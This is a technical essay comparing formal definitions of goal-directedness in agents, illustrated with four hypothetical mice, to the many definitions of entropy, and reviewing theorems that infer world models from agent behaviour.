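- The map-updating mouse plans with a map, and corrects the map when a move leads somewhere unexpected.

While the grid stays the same, every move succeeds, so nothing prompts the last two mice to change their table or map.

An experimenter now alters the floor so that a mouse setting off to the left slides to the right, and vice versa, and gives each mouse many runs. The fixed-table mouse and the fixed-map mouse keep setting off towards the cheese and always miss it. The fixed-map mouse plans flawlessly, but its map is now wrong. The table-rewriting mouse misses for a while and ends up with the opposite table. The map-updating mouse corrects its map and then reaches the cheese by setting off away from it.

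| Mouse | MEG before the change, in nats | Adapts | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-table | 0.69 | no | no |
| Fixed-map | 0.69 | no | yes |
| Table-rewriting | 0.69 | yes | no |
| Map-updating | 0.69 | yes | yes |

Orseau and colleagues' test for telling agents from devices cannot distinguish the four mice either, because it gives them all the same probability of being an agent on the original floor. The verdicts on adaptation are about the mice alone and leave out whoever trained them.

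The fixed-map mouse, like the chess program with built-in rules, plans without adapting. Kenton and colleagues mention six properties, including planning and flexibility, that the AI researcher Richard Ngo expects a goal-directed system to have. They call this a much stronger sense of agency than their own. The six properties together may be a stronger requirement than theirs, but planning alone is not.

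### What behaviour leaves out

No formula can turn MEG scores into verdicts on adaptation. The fixed-table mouse and the table-rewriting mouse both score 0.69, but only the second counts as adapting, so the formula would have to give two answers for the same input. Adding a parameter doesn't help, because the two mice still get the same answer at any value of it. Other behavioural measures, even all of them together, don't help either, because they depend only on the policy and the grid, which are the same for both mice.

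The value of one Rényi entropy doesn't determine the others either. A fair choice among four outcomes has a Shannon entropy of 2 bits and a min-entropy of 2 bits. A distribution with one outcome of probability 1/2 and four of probability 1/8 also has a Shannon entropy of 2 bits, but its min-entropy is 1 bit. Anyone who needs the min-entropy can compute it from the probabilities. But an observer can't tell the four mice apart from their records, which are identical, and has to alter the floor or look inside the mice.

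MacDermott and colleagues suggest that computing MEG under interventions may fix its dependence on a single environment, but leave this to future work. On the altered floor, standard MEG still gives all four mice 0.69, because it scores a policy that always fails as highly as one that always succeeds. If policies that do worse than chance get a minus sign, the two fixed mice score −0.69 and the other two 0.69, which matches the verdicts on adaptation. But this match requires more input, since the observer now needs each mouse's policy on both floors. The signed scores still don't separate the planners from the others.

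Adaptation and planning also cannot be two cut-offs on one scale. If they were, every mouse that passed the harder test would pass the easier one, and at most three of the four combinations in the table could occur. The Rényi entropies do behave like this. A distribution can have at least 1 bit of both Shannon entropy and min-entropy, of neither, or of Shannon entropy only, but not of min-entropy only, because min-entropy never exceeds Shannon entropy.

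### The causal hierarchy theorem

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved a general theorem about the gap between watching a system and intervening on it. They describe a system by a structural causal model, which has hidden background variables with known probabilities, and functions that compute each visible variable from the hidden ones and from other visible ones. Such a model can be used to answer questions about seeing, doing and imagining, which form the three layers of a hierarchy named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives everyday examples. What a symptom reveals about a disease is a question about seeing. Whether an aspirin will cure a headache is a question about doing. Whether the aspirin stopped the headache is a question about imagining, because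 it concerns what would have happened without the aspirin.

Observing a value and setting it can give very different probabilities. Suppose someone rolls two dice, and only their sum and difference are visible. If the sum is 2, the difference must be 0. But if an observer reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the probability that the difference is 0 stays at 1/6.

Bareinboim and colleagues also describe an imaginary drug. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet if everybody took the drug, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. Doctors give the drug mainly to patients with a symptom that occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps these people and harms everyone else.

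In both examples the full model is available, so one can compute every answer. The theorem concerns people who have only data. Suppose half of all patients receive a treatment, and half of each group survive. Bareinboim and colleagues give several models that fit these records, each driven by two hidden coin tosses:

1. One coin decides who gets the treatment and the other decides who survives. The treatment does nothing.
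2. Patients get the treatment if their two coins agree. They survive if the first coin lands heads, and also if the first lands tails, the second lands heads and they have had the treatment. Patients with tails and then heads are the only ones the treatment would save, but their coins differ, so they never get it. Treating everybody would raise survival from 1/2 to 3/4.
3. The first coin decides who gets the treatment. Treated patients survive if the second coin lands heads, and untreated patients if it lands tails.

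A randomised trial would distinguish the second model from the other two, but could not tell those two apart, since half of each group would survive in both. A patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first model, where the treatment does nothing, but would certainly have survived without it in the third.

According to the theorem, if a causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability is zero that the facts at one layer settle all the facts at the layer above. The facts about seeing never settle all the facts about doing. If the visible variables influence each other, a rival model can attribute the whole pattern to one hidden common cause, so that interventions on one variable no longer affect the others. If they don't, a rival model can include an influence that leaves no trace in the records, as in the second treatment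 model. In rare cases, the facts about doing do settle all the facts about imagining. For example, if a coin toss determines X, and Y always copies X, then observation and experiment together settle every counterfactual.

Bareinboim and colleagues add that this does not rule out causal inference in general. Researchers can often estimate the effect of an intervention from observations if they make assumptions about which variables influence which. Similarly, someone who knew that every mouse of a certain breed learns from failure could conclude that a mouse of that breed adapts. The conclusion would be based on knowledge of the breed, not on the record of the mouse's moves.

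MEG goes partly beyond seeing, because it requires knowing what would happen if a different policy were running in the grid. But the only facts it uses about the mouse are the moves it makes in the situations it meets. Adaptation belongs to doing, because it concerns how the mouse's own rule responds when somebody changes the grid. The theorem therefore gives a general reason to expect that behaviour in one environment won't determine adaptation. It covers almost all probabilistic models, so it proves nothing about these four mice in particular, but we can show how they differ without it. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) considers similar cases, in which deterministic models have identical histories but respond differently to interventions, and treats them as a finite instance of the same ambiguity. It also measures how far an experimenter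 must depart from what has already happened to tell the models apart. A single change to the floor is enough to tell the fixed mice from the learning ones.

Planning does not correspond to the layer of imagining. The fixed-table and fixed-map mice compute the same function from the cheese's position to the move. In a model whose only variables are the position, the move and the outcome, they agree on every observation, intervention and counterfactual. A model can distinguish them only if it also has variables for what is in their heads. Reversing the map in the fixed-map mouse's head, for example, would make that mouse set off in the opposite direction, but this intervention is impossible on the fixed-table mouse because it has no map.

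### One input for every definition

A defender of the comparison with entropy can answer that the inputs so far have been too small, and that every definition could take as input the whole system in its world, including the mouse's brain, the grid, and how both would respond to any change. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes each lower level of the hierarchy as a projection of the one above, so the complete causal model determines all the levels. If that model includes variables for the brain, one can use it to compute each mouse's MEG and to work out whether the mouse adapts and whether it plans.

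This is correct, but every collection of measures can meet the requirement of having "the same input" if one combines their separate inputs. The mouse's weight and the colour of its fur are also both functions of a complete description of the mouse, and nobody would conclude that they are two versions of one quantity.

A stricter requirement is that the part of the input one measure uses should constrain the values of the others. Min-entropy is a Rényi entropy that uses only the largest probability, not the whole distribution, but that probability still constrains the Shannon entropy. If the largest probability is 0.8, the Shannon entropy must be at least 0.72 bits, because the distribution (0.8, 0.2) majorizes every other distribution with that maximum. By contrast, a mouse's behavior on the original floor doesn't show whether it adapts or plans, at least in a grid this simple.

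The common-input reply is more interesting if the input is a causal model of modest size, since both MEG and the adaptation definition start from one. But in MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example, the algorithm of Kenton and colleagues finds no agent in an ordinary causal model and finds one once some variables are labelled as mechanisms, although the two versions are essentially the same causal model. MEG is the same for both. MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism, so the algorithm needs information that the causal model alone doesn't contain.

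Kenton and colleagues show that a larger model can supply what is missing. Their example is a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payouts. They start with a model of two successive rounds, in which the program's rule in the second round depends on its choice and payout in the first. They then leave out the first round's choice and payout and merge the two rounds' rules. This gives a model with mechanisms, in which the rule for choosing responds to the rule for payouts. The mechanisms are then the rules that stay in place from round to round. This answers the objection about labels, provided that the common input covers many rounds.

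Even a complete model of the world doesn't specify which part of it to assess for goal-directedness. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), a study of simulated creatures, treats an agent as a predefined set of elements, but acknowledges that one can't always draw the agent's borders in advance. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), the experimenter specifies the boundary, the scale of observation and the time horizon of the interventions, none of which follows from calling something an agent.

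### Reference frames

Perhaps such choices could play the part of α. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame made up of four commitments:

1. A boundary between the system and its surroundings. For a person holding a stick, an example they take from the physicist Niels Bohr, the stick may count as part of the person or not.
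2. A set of causal variables, used to decide whether the system is the source of its actions. A wall that falls over when a wrecking ball hits it is not.
3. A principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Without one, a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees.
4. A standard for which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

Abel and colleagues do not compare frames with the order of an entropy. They also do not define a frame mathematically or give a rule for choosing one, so the comparison has to rely on individual cases.

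The standard for adaptation is close to a scale, because fewer mice count as adaptive as it becomes stricter. If any response to the surroundings counts, all four mice adapt, because they go left or right depending on the cheese. If only a change in the rule from cheese to move counts, two adapt. One can also describe a mouse's whole method of learning as a single fixed rule that gives its next move based on everything that has happened to it so far. If only a change in that rule counts, none adapts. But no standard in this sequence picks out the two planners.

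Some parts of a frame are numbers, such as how many runs the experimenter waits after altering the floor. Two of the mice adapt after enough runs, but none has adapted after zero. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) makes agenthood relative to five choices. Two are time horizons. The other three, which are not numbers, are what counts as outside, which large-scale labels count as objects, and which policy maintains those objects. The paper compares systems only when all five choices match.

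A boundary is even less like a number. The fixed-table mouse fails the adaptation test alone but can pass it together with its trainer. If the boundary also includes the grid, the experimenter has no environment left to alter, and the test gives no result. Widening the boundary therefore doesn't move the result steadily in one direction. Many pairs of boundaries can't even be ordered, because neither contains the other, as with "the mouse and its trainer" and "the mouse and the grid".

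MEG varies in a more orderly way with the choice of goal variables. Suppose the mouse's moves affect its hunger only through the cheese, and its weight only through its hunger. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem on intermediate goals then implies that the mouse's MEG never rises as the goal variable changes from cheese to hunger to weight, just as Rényi entropy never rises as α increases. The theorem also implies that describing the goal variable in finer detail never lowers MEG.

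But these inequalities compare MEG scores with other MEG scores, and their counterpart in information theory is the effect of changing the list of outcomes. Splitting an outcome into several never lowers a distribution's entropy, at any order α. One has to choose both the list and α. The list, like a frame, determines what one is measuring, while α determines how to summarise it. For example, sorting a fair die's faces into odd and even lowers its entropy, while changing α leaves it the same.

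Somebody determined to have a parameter can still construct one. Let A be 1 for a mouse that adapts and 0 for one that doesn't, and define the score

(1 − λ) × MEG + λ × A

This quantity equals MEG at λ = 0 and the result of the adaptation test at λ = 1. A change of parameter can therefore turn one definition into the other, provided that the observer has already collected the inputs for both. The same method would also turn MEG into an unrelated quantity such as body weight, so it doesn't show that the two definitions are related.

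Between its endpoints, λ behaves differently from α. Rényi entropies of every order are additive over independent events, but the scores at λ = 1/2 are not. The table-rewriting mouse scores 0.85 in one grid. In two independent grids its MEG doubles to 1.39, but A is still 1, so it scores 1.19 rather than the 1.69 that additivity would give.

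## Entropies that do not take a probability distribution

The Rényi entropies all take a probability distribution as input, but they don't represent all entropies. Physicists, computer scientists and mathematicians also use the word "entropy" for properties of a gas, a single string of symbols, or a law of motion. *Researchers in an Entropy Wonderland* (Popovic, 2017) lists "How many kinds of entropy are there?" among four major questions facing thermodynamics. If having many measures is harmless only when they share an input, then entropy fails that test, as does goal-directedness.

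### Six entropies and their inputs

A microstate of a gas specifies the position and momentum of every molecule. A macrostate specifies only coarse quantities such as temperature, pressure and volume, so a great many microstates share it.

| Entropy | Input | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clausius | An equilibrium state, compared with a reference state | Heat absorbed divided by temperature, summed along a reversible path between the two |
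| Boltzmann | The macrostate of a single system | Log of the volume of microstates that share the macrostate |
| Gibbs | A probability distribution over microstates | Average surprise |
| Kolmogorov complexity | A single string | Length of the shortest program that prints the string |
| Kolmogorov–Sinai | A law of motion and a probability distribution that it preserves | New information per step |
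| Topological | A continuous law of motion | Growth rate of the number of distinguishable histories |

Gibbs entropy does take a probability distribution. Its formula is the continuous version of Shannon's, multiplied by Boltzmann's constant k. Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy takes a distribution and a law of motion. The other four are defined without probabilities.

### A gas doubles its volume

Suppose a partition divides an insulated box in half, with N molecules of an ideal gas in the left half and nothing in the right. Somebody removes the partition, and the gas spreads through the whole box.

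Clausius's formula applies only to reversible paths, and this expansion is irreversible, so we have to use a reversible process with the same start and end states. If the gas slowly pushes out a piston at constant temperature T until its volume has doubled, it absorbs NkT ln 2 of heat. Dividing by T gives an entropy increase of Nk ln 2. In units of k ln 2, that is N bits, or one bit per molecule.

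Boltzmann's entropy increases by the same amount. Each molecule has twice as much room as before, so the volume of microstates that share the macrostate is 2^N times as large, and its logarithm is N bits larger. Gibbs entropy also increases by N bits if we use a uniform distribution over the possible microstates both before and after the expansion.

In *Entropy*, a survey of how the main entropies are related, Frigg and Werndl (2011) confirm that Boltzmann's and Clausius's entropies agree, up to an additive constant, for an ideal gas in equilibrium. They consider it an open question whether the two also agree when the molecules interact. Gibbs entropy agrees with Clausius's in the cases that matter in practice, but they find that this can be shown only case by case.

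Boltzmann's entropy is also closely linked to Shannon's. Suppose that, partway through the expansion, 800,000 of a million molecules are in the left half of the box. There are 1,000,000! / (800,000! × 200,000!) ways to choose which molecules those are, and the logarithm of this number is 721,918 bits. A million tosses of the bent coin, which lands heads with probability 0.8, have a Shannon entropy of 721,928 bits. The 10-bit gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of molecules, so the gap per molecule approaches zero as that number increases. In Boltzmann's calculation, however, 0.8 is the fraction of molecules on the left, not a probability.

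### Boltzmann and Gibbs away from equilibrium

The Gibbs entropy of the gas increased only because we chose a new distribution after the expansion. If we instead evolve the original distribution by the laws of mechanics, its entropy never changes, because Liouville's theorem implies that a set of microstates keeps its volume as it moves. The set stretches into ever finer threads that run through the whole range of microstates possible after the expansion, but it fills only one part in 2^N of that range. The Boltzmann entropy still increases by N bits.

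Gibbs suggested dividing the space of microstates into small cells and averaging the distribution within each cell. The averaging smooths out the distribution's fine structure, so this coarse-grained entropy can rise. Frigg and Werndl describe when it actually rises as a thorny question.

While the gas is still rushing into the empty half, it has no single temperature or pressure, and Clausius's entropy is undefined, so we can't use measurements of heat to determine which statistical entropy is the right extension of his. In *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy*, Landsman (2026) writes that the differences between Boltzmann's and Gibbs's statistical mechanics "still remain to be sorted out and understood".

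People disagree even about what has been proved. If the molecules are identical and don't interact, the probability of a microstate is a product of single-molecule probabilities, so the Gibbs entropy of the gas is N times that of one molecule. By the law of large numbers, the fraction of molecules in a region is very likely to be close to the probability of finding a given molecule there. Boltzmann's entropy uses that fraction, so the two entropies are then approximately equal.

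In 1965 the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that the Boltzmann and Gibbs entropies differ whenever molecules interact. Frigg and Werndl reply that Jaynes defined Boltzmann's entropy by the single-molecule formula, which matches the volume of the macrostate when the molecules don't interact but apparently not in general. Jaynes's result therefore seems useless to them, and it remains unclear whether the two entropies agree when molecules interact.

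### Thermodynamic and information entropy

Landsman repeats Shannon's story that the mathematician John von Neumann suggested calling Shannon's measure "entropy". He recommended it because the function already had that name in thermodynamics, and because most people don't know what entropy is, so whoever uses the word wins the argument. People still dispute whether thermodynamics and information theory share more than a formula.

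Jaynes held that the probabilities in Gibbs entropy represent what we know about a gas, and that entropy measures how much we don't know. He therefore thought we should use the highest-entropy distribution that fits the measured quantities, since any other would assume something without evidence. He showed that this rule gives the standard distributions of statistical mechanics. *No, but seriously* (2024) attributes a similar view to the mathematical physicist John Baez, for whom entropy is the information we lack about a system but could in principle learn.

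The expanding gas is a problem for this view. Someone who tracked the original distribution exactly would lose no information when the partition is removed, yet Clausius's entropy increases by N bits. A follower of Jaynes can answer that experimenters don't track the distribution. They measure the new volume and temperature and choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits, which discards the fact that the gas was recently all on the left. On this answer, thermodynamic entropy is the information missing when only a few measured quantities are known.

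Frigg and Werndl are more cautious. Clausius defined his entropy from heat and temperature alone, so they see no basis in thermodynamics for interpreting it as disorder or randomness. They accept that all the entropies they survey, except the thermodynamic and topological ones, can be understood as variants of some information-theoretic entropy, but add that these variants have different meanings and uses. Their position seems right for the gas. Both sides accept the mathematical result that the values are equal. Whether the quantities are also the same depends partly on how one interprets probability, which no calculation about the gas will settle.

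Landsman also connects them through the rarity of large fluctuations. When a million molecules move freely about the box, the probability of finding exactly 800,000 in the left half is about 2^(−278,000). The 278,000 is a million times 0.278, the difference between the fair coin's 1 bit and the bent coin's 0.722. Entropy in this sense measures how quickly departures from equilibrium become improbable as a system grows, but Landsman notes that thermodynamic entropy is a concept of equilibrium. Landsman also regards the second law of thermodynamics, that entropy tends to increase, as still poorly understood.

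### A single string

Kolmogorov complexity seems even further from Shannon entropy, since a single string has no probabilities. Andrei Kolmogorov wanted to measure the information in individual objects. He thought probabilities suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but didn't see how to apply them to a novel. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, because one can run a program from another language by adding an interpreter of fixed length.

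The two measures can differ enormously. A source that only ever sends one of two messages has a Shannon entropy of at most 1 bit, but both messages may be long strings that no short program can print. On average, however, they are close. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove that for any computable distribution P over strings,

0 ≤ Σ P(x) K(x) − H(P) ≤ K(P) + c

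Here K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the string x, H(P) is the Shannon entropy, and K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes P's probabilities. The constant c depends only on the programming language.

The lower bound is Shannon's limit on compression, which applies because the shortest programs form a code for the strings. The programs must mark their own ends, so that none is the beginning of another. The upper bound comes from a program that contains a description of P followed by a code word for x. Given P, a code word of about −log P(x) bits is enough, and the average of −log P(x) is the entropy.

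The entropy of a million tosses of the bent coin is 721,928 bits. A program for the distribution needs little more than the numbers 1,000,000 and 0.8, so the average complexity exceeds the entropy by at most a few dozen bits plus a constant. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), also by Grünwald and Vitányi, points out that the excess grows only with the logarithm of the number of tosses. The average complexity per toss therefore tends to 0.722 bits.

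Individual records can be exceptions. Repeating "four heads, one tail" 200,000 times gives a record with a surprise of 721,928 bits, like every other record with 200,000 tails, but a very short program can print it. The probability of getting a record whose shortest program is more than m bits shorter than its surprise is at most 2^(−m), which is less than one in a million for m = 20.

The bound is useful only if the distribution is simple. If P gives probability 1 to a single string of a million bits that has no short program, the entropy is 0 and the average complexity is about a million. This is consistent with the theorem because any program that computes P can be used to find the string, so K(P) is also about a million. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to measure entropy, since no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string.

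### Shared inequalities

The entropy of two random variables together is at most the sum of their separate entropies. Similarly, the complexity of a pair of strings is at most the sum of their complexities, plus a term proportional to the logarithm of their total length. The extra term is there because a program that combines two shorter ones may have to record where the first ends.

Hammer, Romashchenko and colleagues proved in *Inequalities for Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity* that this correspondence holds for all linear inequalities, which compare sums of entropies with fixed coefficients. Such an inequality is true of all random variables exactly when it is true of all strings, up to an error proportional to log n. To see why an inequality true of all strings is also true of all random variables, we can apply it to records of many independent draws. The complexities of these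 records are close to the number of draws times the corresponding entropies. If we divide by the number of draws, we get the inequality for entropies, with an error that vanishes as the number of draws grows.

The same inequalities apply to other inputs. *Inequalities for entropies and dimensions* (2022) mentions an equivalent description in terms of the sizes of subgroups of a group, and Romashchenko, Shen and Vereshchagin, in *Combinatorial Interpretation of Kolmogorov Complexity*, translate each inequality into a statement about finite sets. Hammer and colleagues show that the dimensions of linear spaces obey every linear inequality that entropies obey, and also Ingleton's inequality, which entropies can violate.

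The correspondence fails for some inequalities that hold only under a condition. For example, if A and B are independent, and remain independent given C, then the information that C and D share is at most what they share given A plus what they share given B. *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points* (Kaced and Romashchenko, 2012) shows that strings can meet both conditions up to a logarithmic error and still violate the inequality by an amount proportional to their length.

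This conditional inequality does not carry over to strings because its condition requires exact independence. Complexity is defined only up to a constant, so it makes no sense to require that two strings share exactly zero information. Kaced and Romashchenko show that the Shannon version also fails if the variables meet the condition only in a limit. Three other conditional inequalities carry over to strings, but with an error of order √(n log n) when their conditions hold to within log n.

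### Laws of motion

To compute Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, one divides a system's possible states into finitely many cells and records which cell the system is in at each step. The Shannon entropy of the first n entries, divided by n, approaches a limit as n grows. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is the least upper bound of these limits over all such divisions.

For example, the doubling map takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part. If the two cells are the lower and upper halves of the interval, the record of a number is its binary expansion. For a number drawn uniformly at random, the digits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the entropy is 1 bit per step. A rule that leaves every number unchanged has entropy 0, although it preserves the same uniform distribution.

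According to Frigg and Werndl, Kolmogorov had conjectured that the deterministic systems used in science produce no information, which would have distinguished them from random processes. It was a great surprise that several of these deterministic systems, including some that obey Newton's laws, have positive entropy.

Brudno's theorem connects this entropy to the complexity of a single record. It applies to ergodic systems, whose states can't be split into two sets of positive probability with no movement between them. In such a system, the record's complexity per step tends to the entropy for almost every starting state. The bent coin is such a system if each state is an infinite record of tosses and each step deletes the first toss. Its Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is 0.722 bits, so almost every record has a complexity of 0.722 bits per toss.

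Each condition matters:

- Suppose somebody picks either a fair coin or a two-headed one, with equal probability, and tosses it for ever. The system is not ergodic. Its entropy is 0.5 bits per toss, but almost every record has a complexity per toss of either 1 or 0.
- Under the doubling map, 0.3 goes to 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and back to 0.6, so a short program prints its whole record. Such starting points have a total probability of zero.
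- The cells must be chosen before the starting state. *Effective symbolic dynamics, random points, statistical behavior, complexity and entropy* (2008) recounts Brudno's observation that, for a single path that never starts repeating, the complexity generally has no upper limit if one may choose any finite set of cells. The cells can then be drawn to produce almost any record.

According to *Fiber entropy and algorithmic complexity of random orbits* (2021), Brudno proved the theorem only for systems of symbol sequences. The paper also covers the theorem's extension to general systems, and calls the theorem remarkable for closely connecting two concepts of randomness with very different definitions. Frigg and Werndl mention the theorem too, but conclude that Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is linked to no other entropy except Shannon's. Their conclusion is true only if Kolmogorov complexity doesn't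 count as an entropy.

Topological entropy measures how fast the number of distinguishable histories grows, regardless of their probabilities. There are 2^n possible records of n coin tosses, so the topological entropy of coin tossing is 1 bit per toss, however bent the coin is. By the variational principle, the topological entropy of any continuous rule on a compact space (roughly, one that is bounded and contains its limit points) is the least upper bound of the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropies over all the probability distributions that the rule preserves. For coin tossing, the bent coin gives 0.722 bits per toss and the fair coin gives 1, which is the maximum.

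Frigg and Werndl object to calling the two entropies analogous, because only their formulas are alike. The definition of topological entropy counts sets that may overlap, so these sets can't in general be treated as mutually exclusive outcomes. This is a fair point about meaning, but the variational principle still holds, so a value for either entropy bounds the other.

### Theorems in place of a shared input

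The variety of entropies is therefore harmless where theorems connect them, even if they take different inputs. A programmer with one long record of the bent coin and a statistician with its probabilities both arrive at 0.722 bits per toss, and theorems explain why they agree and when they would not. The disputes are sharpest where such theorems are missing. For a gas on its way to equilibrium, for example, physicists can define each entropy but have no agreed result that connects them all to Clausius's.

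So the definitions of goal-directedness could also take different inputs without being confused, as long as theorems link them. One requirement is already met, since a mouse's internal structure, together with a grid, produces a policy, just as a distribution produces strings and a law of motion produces records.

But the theorems about entropy recover only a number. The tent map doubles any number below one half and sends any other x to 2 − 2x. Like the doubling map, it has an entropy of 1 bit and produces records that look like fair coin tosses, so nobody could tell from a typical record which map produced it. This doesn't matter for entropy, which is the same for both maps. But a theorem that links MEG to adaptation or planning would need evidence or assumptions beyond the records, which are the same for all four mice on the original floor.

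## Theorems that lead from behaviour to internal structure

The four mice leave identical records because each has one goal and lives on one floor. An observer who could give a mouse many goals, and see what it did for each, would have much more evidence. Several recent theorems use such evidence to show what an agent must know about its surroundings.

### The agent structure problem

Scott Garrabrant phrased the question behind this work as whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. John Wentworth described a version of the problem in 2022, and Alex Altair later tried to make it precise in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. Altair defines agent-like behaviour as steering the world towards a specific target in a wide range of environments. Agent-like architecture is the familiar combination of a world model, a planning module and a representation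 of values.

Altair proposes running every policy in every environment of some class, scoring the results, and discarding the policies that do badly. The question is then how much agent structure the remaining policies must have. Look-up tables that copy good policies would also remain, so Altair suggests limiting the length of a policy's description, but not so strictly that planners are excluded. Another option is to add environments until a table receives a sequence of observations for which it has no row. The environments must also be varied enough that short rules of thumb, such as following the left wall of a maze, do badly.

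Altair hopes for a formula that takes the length of a policy's description, how long the policy ran and how well it did, and returns the least agent structure the policy could have. This would be a theorem linking a behavioural definition to a structural one. Nobody has yet defined the degree of agent structure, so Altair does not call the idea a conjecture. Altair would find a disproof just as exciting. Altair compares the project to Shannon's derivation of entropy from a few intuitive requirements, which persuaded people to adopt his definition. If good performance across many environments implied one particular structure, that would be a similar reason to define agents by that structure.

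One reply to the look-up table example is that something, probably a planner, must have filled in the table's rows, so the agent structure would be in its history. Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat similarly, counting it as an agent only together with its designers. This reply may be true, but it doesn't let us infer anything about the table itself.

An easier statement on Altair's list is that successful policies contain a model of their particular environment. People often cite the "good regulator theorem" of Conant and Ashby (1970) for this. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result in *General agents contain world models*, and explain that Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment has a deterministic policy. A deterministic policy need not contain a model of anything, since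 it could take the same action in every state.

### Either-or questions

Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.

A basic goal is a condition on the state and action that the agent must meet now, at the next step, or eventually. Basic goals can form a sequence, whose depth, n, is the number of goals in it. Sequences can be joined by "or", which lets the agent choose between them. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

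The agent picks an action based on the goal it is given and what has happened so far. If its failure rate is δ, then for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. With δ = 0.1, it succeeds at least 72% of the time at a goal that the best policy achieves 80% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can use such an agent's choices to calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

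|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075.

The proof consists of a way to question the agent. Suppose a mouse stands on an icy floor, and an observer wants to know the probability P that it arrives on the right when it sets off to the right from the middle square. The observer gives it a goal with two options:

- Start by moving left. Then set off to the right from the middle 50 times, and arrive on the right at most k times.
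- Start by moving right. Then make the same 50 attempts, and arrive on the right more than k times.

Each attempt adds two basic goals to the sequence, one for setting off and one for where the mouse ends up. Including the opening move, the depth is 101.

Which option is better depends on P. If P is 0.5, the probability of at most 24 arrivals is 0.444 and the probability of more than 24 is 0.556. For k = 25, the two probabilities are swapped. As the observer raises k, a perfect agent therefore takes the second option up to k = 24 and the first from k = 25. The observer sees the switch and estimates P as 25/50. The mouse's first move reveals its choice, so the observer does not have to watch the 50 attempts.

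A mouse with a failure rate of 0.1 must switch at the same point, because the worse option at k = 24 is only 80% as likely to succeed as the better one. If the failure rate is 0.5, the switch can come anywhere from k = 23 to k = 27, which gives an estimate between 0.46 and 0.54. The general bound for that case, 0.1, is looser because it comes from a version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how far the switch can be from the average number of arrivals whatever P is.

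Long goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.99 may have only a hundredth of the best possible chance of success, but if it meets that standard for goals of depth 9,001, the error is again at most 0.075. For rare events, the error can be larger relative to the probability. When P is 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error can be up to 0.005, five times the probability itself, so the agent may know nothing about that transition.

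Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with two older problems: planning, which derives a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from an environment and a policy. Their theorem covers the remaining case, deriving the environment from a policy and a goal. The observer therefore has to know which goal the agent is pursuing at each moment. The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at pursuing goals and doesn't show whether it has goals of its own.

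They also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With questions of up to about 50 attempts, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. But these agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience, so the experiment doesn't show how well the procedure works on agents built without one.

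### Agents with only immediate goals

The theorem requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent is optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state, its choices put no limits on the transition probabilities.

Suppose somebody asks a mouse to be on the right after its next move, and it goes right. This is the best choice if going right works with probability 0.9 and going left with probability 0.1, but also if the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. If both moves are equally likely to work, either is optimal, whatever that probability is. The observer therefore can't rule out any value for either probability on its own. The mouse only has to know which move is better, which doesn't require knowing how well either one works.

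Even the highest possible MEG does not imply a world model in this sense. The mouse that always goes to the cheese has the highest possible MEG for its single decision, but its goal is immediate, so it doesn't need to know any transition probabilities.

### Random choices and average performance

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never chooses at random. Without this assumption, the agent could toss a coin to choose its opening move, and its choices would reveal nothing. It would still have a one-half chance of success, which is at least half of the best possible chance, because one of the two options always comes true if the agent plays well. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that such coin-tossing is the only obstacle to dropping the assumption. The theorem extends to agents that choose at random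 as long as δ is below one half, though with a larger error. In the example with 50 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound rises from 0.075 to 0.12.

Cifuentes also simplifies the questions for agents that don't randomise. The first option in the mouse's goal combines every sequence with at most k successes, and there are very many of these. Asking the agent to choose between r successes in a row and s failures in a row is enough. If a perfect agent prefers one success to two failures, then P is at least (1 − P)², and therefore at least 0.38. With questions like these, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

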